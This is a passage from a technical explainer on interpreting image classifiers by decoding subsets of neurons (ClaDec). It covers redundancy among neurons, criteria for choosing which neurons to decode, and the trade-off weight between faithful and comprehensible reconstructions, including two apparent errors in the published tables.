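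The overlap seems to develop during training. *Shannon observables* (2025) finds that as a digit classifier trains, information about the digit becomes more redundant across neurons and less dependent on particular ones. Language models show something similar in their text embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened these lists and found that keeping the first numbers worked about as well as keeping a random selection. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) finds that shortening such embeddings does especially little harm in classification and clustering.

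These experiments mostly test classification, which only requires enough information to tell the classes apart. A faithful reconstruction requires much more, so the percentages in the table probably understate how many neurons it takes. Dosovitskiy and Brox provide some evidence for this. Setting a random half of AlexNet's activations to zero harmed their reconstructions more than replacing every activation with a simple on-or-off value, although they again did not retrain the decoder. Width also helps reconstruction. *Readout Representation* (2025) found that layers with more dimensions generally tolerated larger changes to their activations before the input could no longer be recovered.

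ClaDec's groups of ten are far smaller than the subsets in the table. ResNet18's layer also has 512 neurons, and it took about 100 to reach 90% of full accuracy on CIFAR-10. The clothing classifier learned its own ten classes directly and may well need fewer, but the overlays show that ten neurons were too few for some classes. Similarly, when Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, the loss of accuracy was concentrated in a few classes.

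### Good pictures from dispensable neurons

Because of this redundancy, a good reconstruction does not show that the network needs the neurons in S. Suppose someone divides ResNet50's layer at random into ten groups of about 205 neurons. Based on the table, each group alone should support roughly 90% of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10. No single group is indispensable, since the other nine would remain without it. But a researcher who decoded only one group and got a good result could easily conclude that the network stores its knowledge of the classes there.

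Decoding the complement, all the neurons outside S, is a useful check. If the same detail appears in both pictures, the layer also carries it outside S. The check does not show which of the copies the next layer uses.

### A layer with two neurons

The opposite mistake is to dismiss neurons because their picture is poor. A layer with two neurons is enough to show what is wrong with that. As in the earlier linear example, the input consists of two independent numbers with mean zero, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 1. The neurons are

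a = x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂.

Without any neurons, a decoder does best by returning (0, 0), which gives an average squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. Neuron a is the same as the regression model in the earlier example, so decoding from it again gives an error of 9.

Neuron b mixes the two numbers, and its variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The best linear estimate of x₁ multiplies b by the covariance of x₁ and b, which is 9, divided by the variance of b. That gives 0.9b. The same rule gives 0.1b for x₂. The remaining errors are

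9 − 9²/10 = 0.9 for x₁ and 1 − 1²/10 = 0.9 for x₂,

or 1.8 in total. With both neurons, the decoder can subtract one from the other to get x₁ = b − a, and the error is zero.

| Neurons decoded | Best linear output | Error in x₁ | Error in x₂ | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| a | (0, a) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| b | (0.9b, 0.1b) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| a and b | (b − a, a) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

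Neuron a carries all of x₂, while b accounts for only a tenth of x₂'s variance, yet b looks five times as good as a by total reconstruction error. If the network's answer is x₂ and the next layer reads it from a, deleting a destroys the answer while deleting b changes nothing, even though b gives the better reconstruction.

In images, overall brightness and large shapes correspond to x₁ because they affect many pixels at once. Decoding a neuron that responds only to a small buckle would give a poor picture of a handbag, even if the classifier relied on the buckle to recognise the bag.

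Trained networks can be just as lopsided. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, a simple linear one and a complex nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the complex one only about 5%. Even the neurons that encoded the complex feature tended to respond more to the simple one. The gap narrowed when the network learned the complex feature first, so the imbalance partly reflects the order of learning. Lampinen and colleagues measured variance in activations, whereas ClaDec's loss measures variance in pixels, but judging neurons by either measure means using variance as a proxy for importance.

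### Why contributions do not add up

A neuron's contribution to the reconstruction can depend on which other neurons the decoder already has, so a researcher cannot, in general, decode the neurons separately and add up the results. In the two-neuron layer, a alone lowers the error by 1 and b alone lowers it by 8.2, a total of 9.2. Together they lower it by 10, because the decoder can use a to work out how much of b is due to x₂. The contribution of a is therefore 1 if the decoder receives it first and 1.8 if the decoder already has b, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

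Overlap has the opposite effect. Suppose the layer has a third neuron, c, that is an exact copy of b. Either b or c alone lowers the error by 8.2, and using both also lowers it by 8.2.

Information theory has names for these cases. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a way to divide up the information that several variables give about a target. *Unique* information comes from one variable alone, *redundant* information is available from more than one, and *synergistic* information appears only when variables are combined. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates pure synergy with two random bits and a target that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. If the target were a black or white pixel, a decoder given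 one bit would output mid-grey every time, and a decoder given both would always be right. The number of terms grows so fast that calculating the full decomposition is impractical beyond a few variables, which rules it out for a real layer.

In practice, overlap may be the more common case. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) switched off internal features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, one at a time and then together. The joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 times for groups of three, and no combination showed synergy. All the features in a group belonged to the same biological pathway, though, so overlap was to be expected.

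Even when pictures can be added, a viewer may not be able to predict the sum from its parts. Shu builds a picture for a class by adding the pictures of all channels, each multiplied by the classifier's weight for that channel. The channels with positive weights together show both the object and its background, and so do the channels with negative weights. In the sum, much of the background cancels and the object stands out. Someone who saw only one group's picture would conclude that its channels had as much to do with the background as with the object.

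For the same reason, the neurons that do best individually don't always form the best group. Among a, b and the copy c, the two with the lowest individual errors are b and c, and decoding them together leaves an error of 1.8. Replacing c with a reduces the error to zero, even though a is by far the worst of the three on its own.

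## Choosing which neurons to decode

A layer of 512 neurons contains about 3 × 10²⁰ different groups of ten, so nobody can decode them all to find the most revealing one. Researchers need a criterion for choosing neurons, and the right one depends on their question. Suppose the clothing classifier mistakes a handbag for a shirt. A researcher who wants to know what the handle contributes would decode the neurons that respond to that part of the picture. A researcher who wants to know how the classifier recognises bags in general would look for neurons that respond differently to bags than to other clothing. The neurons that pushed the classifier towards "shirt" for this bag may be a different group, and some of them may normally have little to do with bags.

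### Channels, positions and single units

The neurons of a convolutional layer form a grid with many channels, and each neuron detects one pattern in one place. A subset can be chosen by channel, by position or by neither. The VGG clothing classifier has a 2 by 2 grid with 512 channels, or 2,048 neurons, just before its last convolutional layer. Each channel has four neurons, and each position has 512.

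Choosing neurons by channel helps to study what the classifier detects, while choosing them by position helps to study where it detects it. But the whole picture can influence every position in a deep layer, as in the network that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted. A neuron in the 2 by 2 layer can respond to an area 87 pixels wide, although the images are only 32 pixels wide. The second convolutional layer is better for studying a handle, because its neurons respond to areas only 7 pixels wide.

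In the last convolutional layer, the grid has shrunk to a single position, so each of the 512 neurons is a whole channel. Schneider and Vlachos used this layer for their subset experiments, so they never had to choose between channels and positions.

### Arbitrary sets

Taking neurons in numerical order, as Schneider and Vlachos did, requires no labels or extra computation and prevents the researcher's expectations from influencing the choice. But an arbitrary set isn't chosen to answer any particular question. The picture decoded from it shows roughly what information ten neurons in that layer tend to carry, which can be a lot because the information in different neurons overlaps so much. Arbitrary sets are therefore most useful as a baseline for sets chosen for a reason.

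### Ranking by activation or by class

A simple criterion for a single image is to take its most active neurons. However, some neurons are highly active for almost every image, and they would appear at the top of every list. Comparing average activations between classes avoids this. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a ranking of this kind called Probeless. If qᵢ(z) is the average activation of neuron i over all examples with label z, its score is

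rᵢ = Σ |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)|,

summed over all pairs of labels. For bags against everything else, this is just the difference between two averages. It takes seconds to compute and involves no training.

The score doesn't account for how much a neuron varies within each class. Suppose one neuron averages 10 for bags and 8 for other clothing, but typically varies from its average by 5 within each class. Another averages 1 for bags and 0 for other clothing, and typically varies by only 0.1. The first neuron scores 2 and the second scores 1, although the second separates bags from other clothing almost perfectly. Dividing each difference by the neuron's typical variation corrects this. It doesn't correct for overlap between neurons, so the ten highest-scoring neurons may be near-copies of one another.

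Selecting neurons by what they respond to can also lead to circular reasoning. If a researcher selects neurons because they respond to bags, a decoded picture of a bag only confirms the selection. The informative parts of the picture are the details that were not part of the selection criterion, such as the length of the handle.

### Ranking by probe weights

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a method that ranks neurons by the absolute value of their weights in a linear probe, largest first.

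Probe weights can identify neurons that are useful only in combination. The two-neuron layer described earlier had a = x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂. A probe for x₁ learns b − a, so both neurons get weights of equal size. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time would score neuron a at zero, because a alone carries no information about x₁. But the large weight on a could mislead someone into thinking that a carries x₁.

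Overlap between neurons can also distort rankings based on probe weights. If a neuron with a weight of 1 has an exact copy in the layer, a penalty on squared weights will split that weight into 0.5 and 0.5, and both neurons may then rank below a less informative one with a weight of 0.6. A penalty on absolute weights may instead keep one copy and drop the other arbitrarily. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combines the two penalties in an *elastic net*, which lets the probe use both individual neurons and groups. It found that some grammatical categories, such as verbs, involve many neurons, while interjections involve only a few. A fixed subset size will therefore suit some concepts better than others.

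### Ranking by the effect of removing a neuron

If the question is what drives the classifier's decision, the most direct criterion is how much the decision changes without the neuron. This is easy to calculate for the last convolutional layer of the clothing classifier, because the next layer simply computes a weighted sum for each class c:

score(c) = b(c) + Σⱼ w(c, j) · aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Setting neuron j to zero lowers the score by exactly w(c, j) · aⱼ.

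Zero is often a poor point of comparison. A neuron that always has an activation of 5, with a weight of 2, adds 10 to the score of every image, so it cannot explain why the classifier treats one image differently from another. Replacing the activation with its average āⱼ solves the problem, since the change is then w(c, j) · (aⱼ − āⱼ), which is zero for this neuron. For the bag mistaken for a shirt, the relevant quantity is the effect on the gap between the two scores:

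[w(shirt, j) − w(bag, j)] · (aⱼ − āⱼ).

The neurons with the largest positive values did most to push this image towards "shirt".

Earlier layers have no such exact formula. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time and rerun the rest of the network, or use derivatives to estimate the effect of removing each one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two such estimates to select neurons in a language model. Both multiply the change in a neuron's activation by a derivative of the output.

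An ordinary derivative can badly misestimate the effect of removing a neuron. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an activation of 3, the derivative is zero, yet removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Integrated gradients* averages the derivative along the path from 0 to 3, which gives 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes through the model to compute the average. Their other method, RelP, needs only one because it replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for the given input.

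Rankings by effect miss neurons that have a backup. If a later layer can get the same detail from either of two neurons, removing one changes nothing, so both rank low even though the network depends on the pair. The highest-ranked neurons may also produce poor pictures, as with the neuron that responded only to a small buckle.

### Sets found without labels

The criteria for classes and properties need labels, so they can only be used to find neurons for concepts that somebody already thought of. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* also ranks neurons without labels, by how strongly they correlate across several networks. A pattern that several networks learn independently is less likely to be an accident of training, but it may not matter to any particular decision.

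Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, start from a single image and look for the neurons that it shares with similar images. They reduce each neuron to its *activation state*, which is 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. The list of states for an image is its *configuration*, and the *configuration distance* between two images is the number of neurons whose states differ. The method then has four steps:

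1. Find the k training images closest to the target by configuration distance, counting the target itself. The remaining training images serve as the comparison group.
2. Keep only the neurons that have the same state in all k images.
3. Score each remaining neuron by |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the share of the k images in which it is active and qᵢ is the share of the comparison group in which it is active.
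4. Select the t neurons with the highest scores.

A neuron that is active in all k images and in 5% of the others scores 0.95. One that is active in all k images and in 97% of the others scores 0.03. A neuron that is inactive in all k images but active in 90% of the others scores 0.90, so the method can also select a neuron for being inactive.

The states of the selected neurons define a *Relaxed Decision Region*, which contains every image that has the same state as the target in all t neurons. With simple on-or-off nonlinearities, the rest of the network acts as a single linear function on images that share the states of all later neurons. These groups of images are usually tiny. Requiring only t neurons to match relaxes the condition, hence the name, and enlarges the group. A smaller t gives a larger region and a more general concept. Chang and colleagues found that 9 to 15 neurons and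 5 to 10 neighbours worked well in the second-to-last convolutional block of their networks.

Selecting neurons one at a time minimises the method's objective, which is the average number of mismatches among the k images minus the average number among the others. A selected neuron adds (1 − pᵢ) − (1 − qᵢ) = qᵢ − pᵢ if its required state is 1, and pᵢ − qᵢ if it is 0. The smaller of these is −|pᵢ − qᵢ|. The total is a sum over neurons, so choosing the t neurons with the highest scores, |pᵢ − qᵢ|, minimises it. Because it is a sum of separate terms, the objective does not account for overlap between neurons.

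Chang and colleagues tested the regions on networks trained only to tell cats from dogs. They built regions around 50 randomly chosen pet photographs and measured *purity*, the share of images in a group showing the same breed as the target. Every method produced groups of the same size.

| How the group was formed | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed Decision Region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
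| Direction fitted to the same neighbours | 0.314 | 0.387 | 0.323 |
| Nearest images by configuration distance | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Nearest images by Euclidean distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

The selected neurons gave the purest groups, but more than half the images in a typical group still showed another breed. Most of the improvement over ordinary nearest neighbours came from the configuration distance, which raised purity by 0.05 to 0.16. Selecting neurons added another 0.02 to 0.08. In MobileNetV2, plain nearest neighbours by configuration distance did slightly better than the regions on a related measure, the entropy of the breeds in a group. The comparison does not include randomly selected neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the selection rule itself contributed.

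The method can be adapted to explain mistakes by changing the comparison group. When a network mistook a French bulldog for a Saluki, a slender breed of hound, Chang and colleagues compared the image's neighbours with images of French bulldogs only. The resulting region contained images with long legs, which they identify as the cause of the error. For the bag mistaken for a shirt, the comparison group would be other bags. Such a region shows what the image shares with its neighbours, but removing the selected neurons would test more directly whether they caused the mistake.

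Chang and colleagues explain their neurons by showing images from the region. Someone could also train a decoder on the selected neurons, though nobody appears to have tried it. This would take a lot of computation, because each target image has its own set of neurons and would need its own decoder. The decoder would also receive full activations instead of on-or-off states, so it could recover details that did not affect the selection.

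### When a good result hides a bad ranking

Researchers commonly test a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, so it can be high for badly chosen neurons or low for good ones.

They separated the two using a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 activations per layer. They compared three rankings in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. One ranking came from Probeless, another from the linear probe's weights, and the third from repeatedly adding whichever neuron most improved a Gaussian probe, which assumes bell-shaped activations. They tested every ranking with both probes, along with random rankings and reversed rankings that put the supposedly worst neurons first.

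In almost half of the combinations, the original rankings did better than the random one and the reversed rankings did worst, as expected. In the others, one probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its own top neurons. Sometimes this was the Gaussian probe, partly because it tended to memorise individual words, and sometimes it was the linear probe, because the Gaussian probe's assumption about the shape of the activations failed. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when the sets were small, and did better with its own only for larger sets.

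As with a probe, a decoder's results depend partly on the decoder itself. If two researchers select neurons in different ways and train different decoders, the clearer picture may come from the better decoder or the stronger generative prior rather than the better selection. Comparing selections fairly requires the same decoder architecture, training images and training time for each. It also helps to decode the lowest-ranked neurons, because if the bottom ten give as good a picture as the top ten, the ranking is of little use for choosing neurons.

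Antverg and Belinkov also point out that probes measure what information neurons carry, not whether the model uses it. To test use, they altered the top-ranked neurons and checked whether the model's predicted word changed as intended, for example from "makes" to "made". Setting neurons to zero was of little use. In layer 2, about 400 of the 768 neurons could usually be set to zero without affecting the output, and the errors that eventually appeared were mostly unrelated to the attribute. Shifting the neurons' values from the average for one label towards the average for the other worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons selected by Probeless produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, compared with 0% when 50 were set to zero.

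Probeless was the most effective ranking in most of these tests, although it had usually trailed the others with probes. The test may favour it somewhat, because each neuron's shift is proportional to the difference between its averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. Still, the Gaussian ranking did well with probes and mostly poorly here, which shows that the best neurons for reading a property are not always the best for changing it. Choosing the neurons that give a decoder the sharpest reconstruction is therefore a poor way to find out what drives a decision.

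### Neurons or directions

All of these methods assume that it makes sense to explain a set of neurons. A common objection is that networks represent concepts as *directions*, meaning particular combinations of activations across many neurons. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec used images with labelled regions to find combinations of neurons that represent a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the relation between neurons and concepts as many-to-many, since one neuron may represent several concepts and several neurons may represent one.

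One explanation for this is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons respond to laces with activations (1, 0), to a collar with (0, 1) and to a handle with (1, 1). If laces and collars never appear on the same item, (1, 1) always means a handle, so two neurons can represent three concepts. But a decoder that receives only the first neuron gets a 1 for both laces and a handle, so it produces an overlay of a shoe and a bag, just like the overlays from ClaDec's small subsets. Adding the second neuron would let the decoder distinguish the two, but no subset of neurons responds only to the handle.

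Single neurons with a clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* cites earlier work in which only 5,203 of 307,200 neurons (1.7%) received a high-scoring explanation. Many researchers have therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*. Unlike the reference autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder takes activations as its input and rewrites them as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept.

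Arora and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation Transluce, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, so their features miss part of the network's computation. One concept may also split across several features, and each autoencoder must be trained separately. To compare neurons with autoencoder features, they looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked the units by estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 other pairs. They replaced every unit outside the selection with its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct form remained. They also ran the test with only the selected units replaced.

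About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, which is about as few units as sparse autoencoders need. Getting the number this low depended on using RelP instead of integrated gradients and on taking each neuron's activation immediately after the nonlinearity, before the next step of the layer mixes the neurons together. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed outputs, which required about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity encourages the network to keep different information in different neurons because it acts on each neuron separately. The same reasoning would apply to image classifiers, and Schneider and Vlachos do decode their VGG layers after the nonlinearity.

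In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The ranking selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, such as one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

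These results are good evidence that a small set of neurons can control a particular behaviour, but weaker evidence that each neuron has a single meaning, because the 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports neurons that often match natural concepts, but its models were trained with most of their connections set to zero. This made them less capable, and the approach does not help explain an existing network.

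ClaDec's decoder only needs a list of numbers, so it could receive the strength of a direction, Σⱼ uⱼ · aⱼ, instead of the activations of a subset of neurons. In the example of laces, collars and handles, a sparse autoencoder might provide a separate feature for each concept, and a decoder could then show the handle on its own, but the sparse autoencoder's errors would carry over into the explanation. Neurons are simpler to start with, especially for questions about a whole class or decision, where mixing concepts is less of a problem.

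### Biological data from the visual cortex

Neuroscientists face a similar choice, because single neurons in the higher visual cortex often respond to several properties at once. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from two macaques, with 58 channels in one and 110 in the other. Its method, MIG-Vis, compresses each recording into 24 learned numbers in four groups of six, then uses an image generator to show what changes when a group's numbers change. The groups combine many recorded neurons, so they are closer to directions than to subsets. One group mainly controlled an object's rotation and another its category, but Wang and colleagues had trained those two with rotation and category labels. The other two, trained without labels, changed details within a category, and the evidence for what they encode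 consists of generated pictures.

### A procedure for choosing neurons

Before training a decoder, the researcher should write down the question, the selection criterion, the number of neurons and the measure of success. Otherwise, the researcher can too easily try several criteria and keep the one that gives the most attractive picture. The measure has to fit the question. If the question is about a handle, the measure might be the reconstruction error in that part of the image. If it is about a class, the measure might be how well the reconstructions separate that class from the others. The researcher should judge the neurons on images that were not used to select them.

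The chosen set should then be compared with random sets of the same size and kind, each with its own decoder of the same architecture. If the criterion selects whole channels, the random sets should also consist of whole channels. Matching how often the neurons are active would help too, because a random set may contain neurons that are silent for almost every image, and any criterion that avoids silent neurons would then do better. With 19 random sets, a criterion that is no better than chance has a 1 in 20 probability of coming first. This takes 20 decoders in total, which is feasible for small images like those in Fashion-MNIST.

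Repeating the selection on a different half of the images shows whether the criterion is stable. Two random groups of ten from a layer of 512 share about 0.2 neurons on average (10 × 10 / 512), so an overlap of five or six would be substantial. Antverg and Belinkov made the same kind of comparison between languages and found that the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and French had 70 in common, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

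Finally, the researcher should repeat the experiment with other random seeds, the starting values that make training runs differ. Retraining only the decoder shows how much of the picture depends on the decoder. Retraining the classifier is a harder test, and the researcher must then use the criterion to select neurons again, because neuron 17 in one classifier doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. If the newly selected neurons give similar pictures, the result probably holds for classifiers of this kind; otherwise it may be peculiar to one network.

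## Setting the balance between faithfulness and comprehensibility

Schneider and Vlachos found that when the decoder is trained only to reproduce the original images, its pictures seem to show more about the images than about the classifier. They therefore added a second goal, making pictures that the classifier recognises. The two goals conflict, since a perfect copy of the photograph would show nothing about the network, and training for recognition alone makes the pictures unreadable. The *trade-off weight* α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much each goal counts.

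### Measuring comprehensibility by closeness to the input

Schneider and Vlachos measure comprehensibility by how close the reconstruction is to the original image. They argue that people are more familiar with the things in the training images than with the concepts inside a network, so pictures that resemble the training images should be easier to understand. They also report how much ClaDec's loss exceeds that of the reference autoencoder, which they regard as the best "trivial" explanation a decoder can produce.

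Their argument is about resemblance to the training images in general, but the measure compares each reconstruction with one particular image. For example, the input might be an odd handbag with a very short handle, and the decoder might return a sharp picture of an ordinary handbag. A viewer will recognise it immediately, yet the measure penalises every pixel of the wrong handle. By this measure, no reconstruction can be more comprehensible than the original image, but in about 1% of the replies in Schneider and Vlachos's user study, people could recognise the reconstructed object and not the original.

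Squared pixel error also penalizes small shifts more heavily than people do. Suppose a bag has a vertical strap one pixel wide, with brightness 200 on a black background. A decoder that draws the strap one pixel too far left gets two pixels wrong in each row, for an error of 2 × 200² = 80,000. A decoder that leaves out the strap gets one pixel wrong in each row, for an error of 40,000. The picture without a strap therefore scores as more comprehensible.

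Reconstruction loss still helps detect when pictures become unreadable, because it then rises enormously. But it is a poor basis for choosing between two settings with similar losses, and looking at the pictures is more reliable for that.

### A loss with two terms

The full ClaDec loss for an image X with true class Y is

(1 − α) · Σᵢ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² + α · Loss(C(X̂), Y),

where X̂ = D(S(X)) is the reconstruction and C(X̂) is the classifier's output when it receives the reconstruction as its input. The squared error rewards resemblance to the original image. The other term, the *classification loss*, rewards pictures that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A common choice for it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 then costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.

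A simplified example shows what the second term does to a picture. Suppose that the decoder only has to choose the length h of a bag's handle, and that the activations reveal the true length x. The classifier recognises bags best when the handle is 4 pixels long, and its loss grows as 0.1 · (h − 4)². The decoder then minimises

(1 − α)(h − x)² + 0.1α(h − 4)²,

and the best length is a weighted average of x and 4:

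h = [(1 − α)x + 0.4α] / [(1 − α) + 0.1α].

| α | Handle drawn when x = 10 | Handle drawn when x = 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The two handles become more alike as α grows. Schneider and Vlachos saw the same in their handbag reconstructions, where the handles varied a lot when α was close to 0 and were fairly uniform when it was large. They infer that the classifier has learned a kind of prototype, and that parts of a picture that stay close to the input already match it.

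A part can also stay the same because it does not affect the classification loss. If this were true of the handle, the 0.1 in the formula would be 0, and the decoder would draw the true length x at every α below 1. An unchanged handle can therefore be either typical of bags or irrelevant to the classifier. Changes are more informative if they grow with α, because a change already present at α = 0 comes from missing information or decoder error.

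The example also suggests why the pictures become unreadable at α = 1, where the squared error has zero weight. Any positive weight keeps the details that the classifier ignores close to the original. Without the squared error, the loss doesn't determine those details, so the decoder can draw them in any way.

### What happened when Schneider and Vlachos varied α

Schneider and Vlachos trained decoders with several values of α for a VGG and a ResNet classifier. For each setting, they also trained an *evaluation classifier*, a new network that learns only from the reconstructions, and used its accuracy as a stand-in for faithfulness. (How good a stand-in it is will be discussed later.)

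| α | VGG, reconstruction loss | VGG, evaluation accuracy | ResNet, reconstruction loss | ResNet, evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 0.882 | 12.2 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.901 | 13.3 | 0.909 |
| 0.99 | not reported | not reported | 19.0 | 0.911 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.903 | 34.5 | 0.911 |
| 1 | 285.5 | 0.903 | 416.5 | 0.912 |

For VGG, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the loss by 11% and accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, out of a total gain of 2.1 points over the whole range. Raising α further to 0.999 tripled the loss and added another 0.2 points of accuracy, and the final step to 1 multiplied the loss by 11 without improving accuracy. ResNet followed the same pattern. Between 0 and 0.9, its loss rose by 9% and its accuracy by 1.1 points out of a possible 1.4.

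The small gains at settings above 0.9 may not be real. Each figure is an average of five runs, and accuracy typically varied by 0.002 to 0.003 between runs, as much as it differed among the settings from 0.9 to 1. Accuracy may also have leveled off because it was near its limit, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information about the class than the activations it comes from. In the earlier experiment on training time, where the losses were of a similar size, the classifier itself reached an accuracy of 0.904.

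Even a modest weight on the squared error produced recognisable shapes in the pictures, which became steadily sharper and more detailed as that weight grew. At α = 1, the results were much less repeatable. The standard deviation of the reconstruction loss was about 18% of its average for both networks, compared with less than 2% at α = 0.

Schneider and Vlachos conclude that an α only slightly above 0 already has a strong effect. That may be true, but the smallest positive value they report is 0.9, so their results don't show whether 0.1 or 0.5 would give the same accuracy with an even smaller increase in loss.

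### Why α = 0.9 does not mean 90% faithful

The effect of α depends on the scale of the two losses. Dividing the formula by 1 − α gives the squared error plus α/(1 − α) times the classification loss. This ratio is 9 at α = 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. At α = 0.9, removing one unit of classification loss therefore lowers the total loss as long as it adds less than 9 units of squared error.

Schneider and Vlachos add up the squared error over all pixels. If another researcher averages it over the 1,024 pixels, the same balance requires a ratio of 9/1,024, or an α of about 0.009. Using 0.9 with averaged errors would give the classification loss about a thousand times as much relative weight as in the original experiment. The range of the brightness values also affects the balance. Anyone who reuses an α from the papers should check both details in the code, especially since Schneider and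 Vlachos wrote their public code in PyTorch, while the paper's original code used TensorFlow.

The scale of the losses also differs within the journal paper. The VGG figures in the table above come from the conference version, and their losses can't be compared with those in the earlier table of layers, where the last convolutional layer of the VGG clothing classifier had a loss of 0.109.

### Two errors in the published tables

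In a table in their conference paper, Schneider and Vlachos labelled the values of α the opposite way round from their equation. A reader who relied on the table would change α in the wrong direction and get less readable pictures instead of clearer ones. The journal version has the correct labels.

The other error is still in the journal version, where the classification loss column does not fit the equation. For VGG at α = 0.9, the column gives 0.75, so the total should be 0.1 × 8.35 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.51, but the reported total is 0.84. In every row with α above 0, for both networks, the values in the column equal α(1 − α) times the *reconstruction* loss, apart from rounding. In this row, for example, 0.9 × 0.1 × 8.35 = 0.75. The column therefore seems to contain a rescaled copy of the reconstruction loss, and no conclusion should rest on it. The reconstruction losses and evaluation accuracies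 do not depend on it.

### True labels and the network's own predictions

The classification loss compares the classifier's prediction for the reconstruction with Y, the true class of the image. This is an odd choice for an explanation, because if the classifier labels a handbag as a shirt, a faithful picture should help show why. The loss instead rewards the decoder for producing a picture that the classifier labels as a bag.

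The decoder never receives the label, so it can only do this if the activations still distinguish this bag from real shirts. The picture then shows information that the activations carry but the classifier failed to use properly, and it hides the mistake. The picture from the final layer that showed a handwritten 9 as a 7 was informative because training did not reward the decoder for restoring the 9.

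Instead of the true label, the classification loss could use the class that the network predicted or its full list of class probabilities. Suppose a group of training images all produce the same activations, and the classifier gives each of them a 60% probability of being a shirt and 40% of being a bag, but 90% of them are actually bags and the rest are shirts. If q is the probability of "bag" that the classifier gives to the reconstruction, the average classification loss with true labels is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9.

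| What the second term compares with | Best verdict on the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| true label | 10% shirt, 90% bag |
| predicted class | 100% shirt |
| full list of probabilities | 60% shirt, 40% bag |

Training with true labels reverses the classifier's answer. Training with the predicted class preserves the answer but exaggerates the classifier's confidence, whereas training with the full list of probabilities preserves both the answer and the confidence.

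The choice between the true label and the predicted class matters more when the classifier is often wrong about the images used to train the decoder. Many networks make far fewer mistakes on their own training data than on new images, and if the classifier is always right about the decoder's training images, the label and the prediction are identical. This may have been close to the case in ClaDec's experiments. If the reported totals are correct, subtracting the reconstruction part leaves a classification loss of about 0.01 or less at every α from 0.9 upwards. The classifier gets about a tenth of the test images wrong, so such a low loss would be very hard to achieve on them, and the totals probably come from training images. The choice becomes important for a weaker classifier or a decoder trained on fresh data, and a researcher can check whether it matters by counting the images for which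 label and prediction differ.

Using the network's own output in the second term also avoids the need for labels, because the network can produce a prediction for any image. If the term uses Y instead, any α above 0 requires a label for every training image.

### Requiring the network's output to survive

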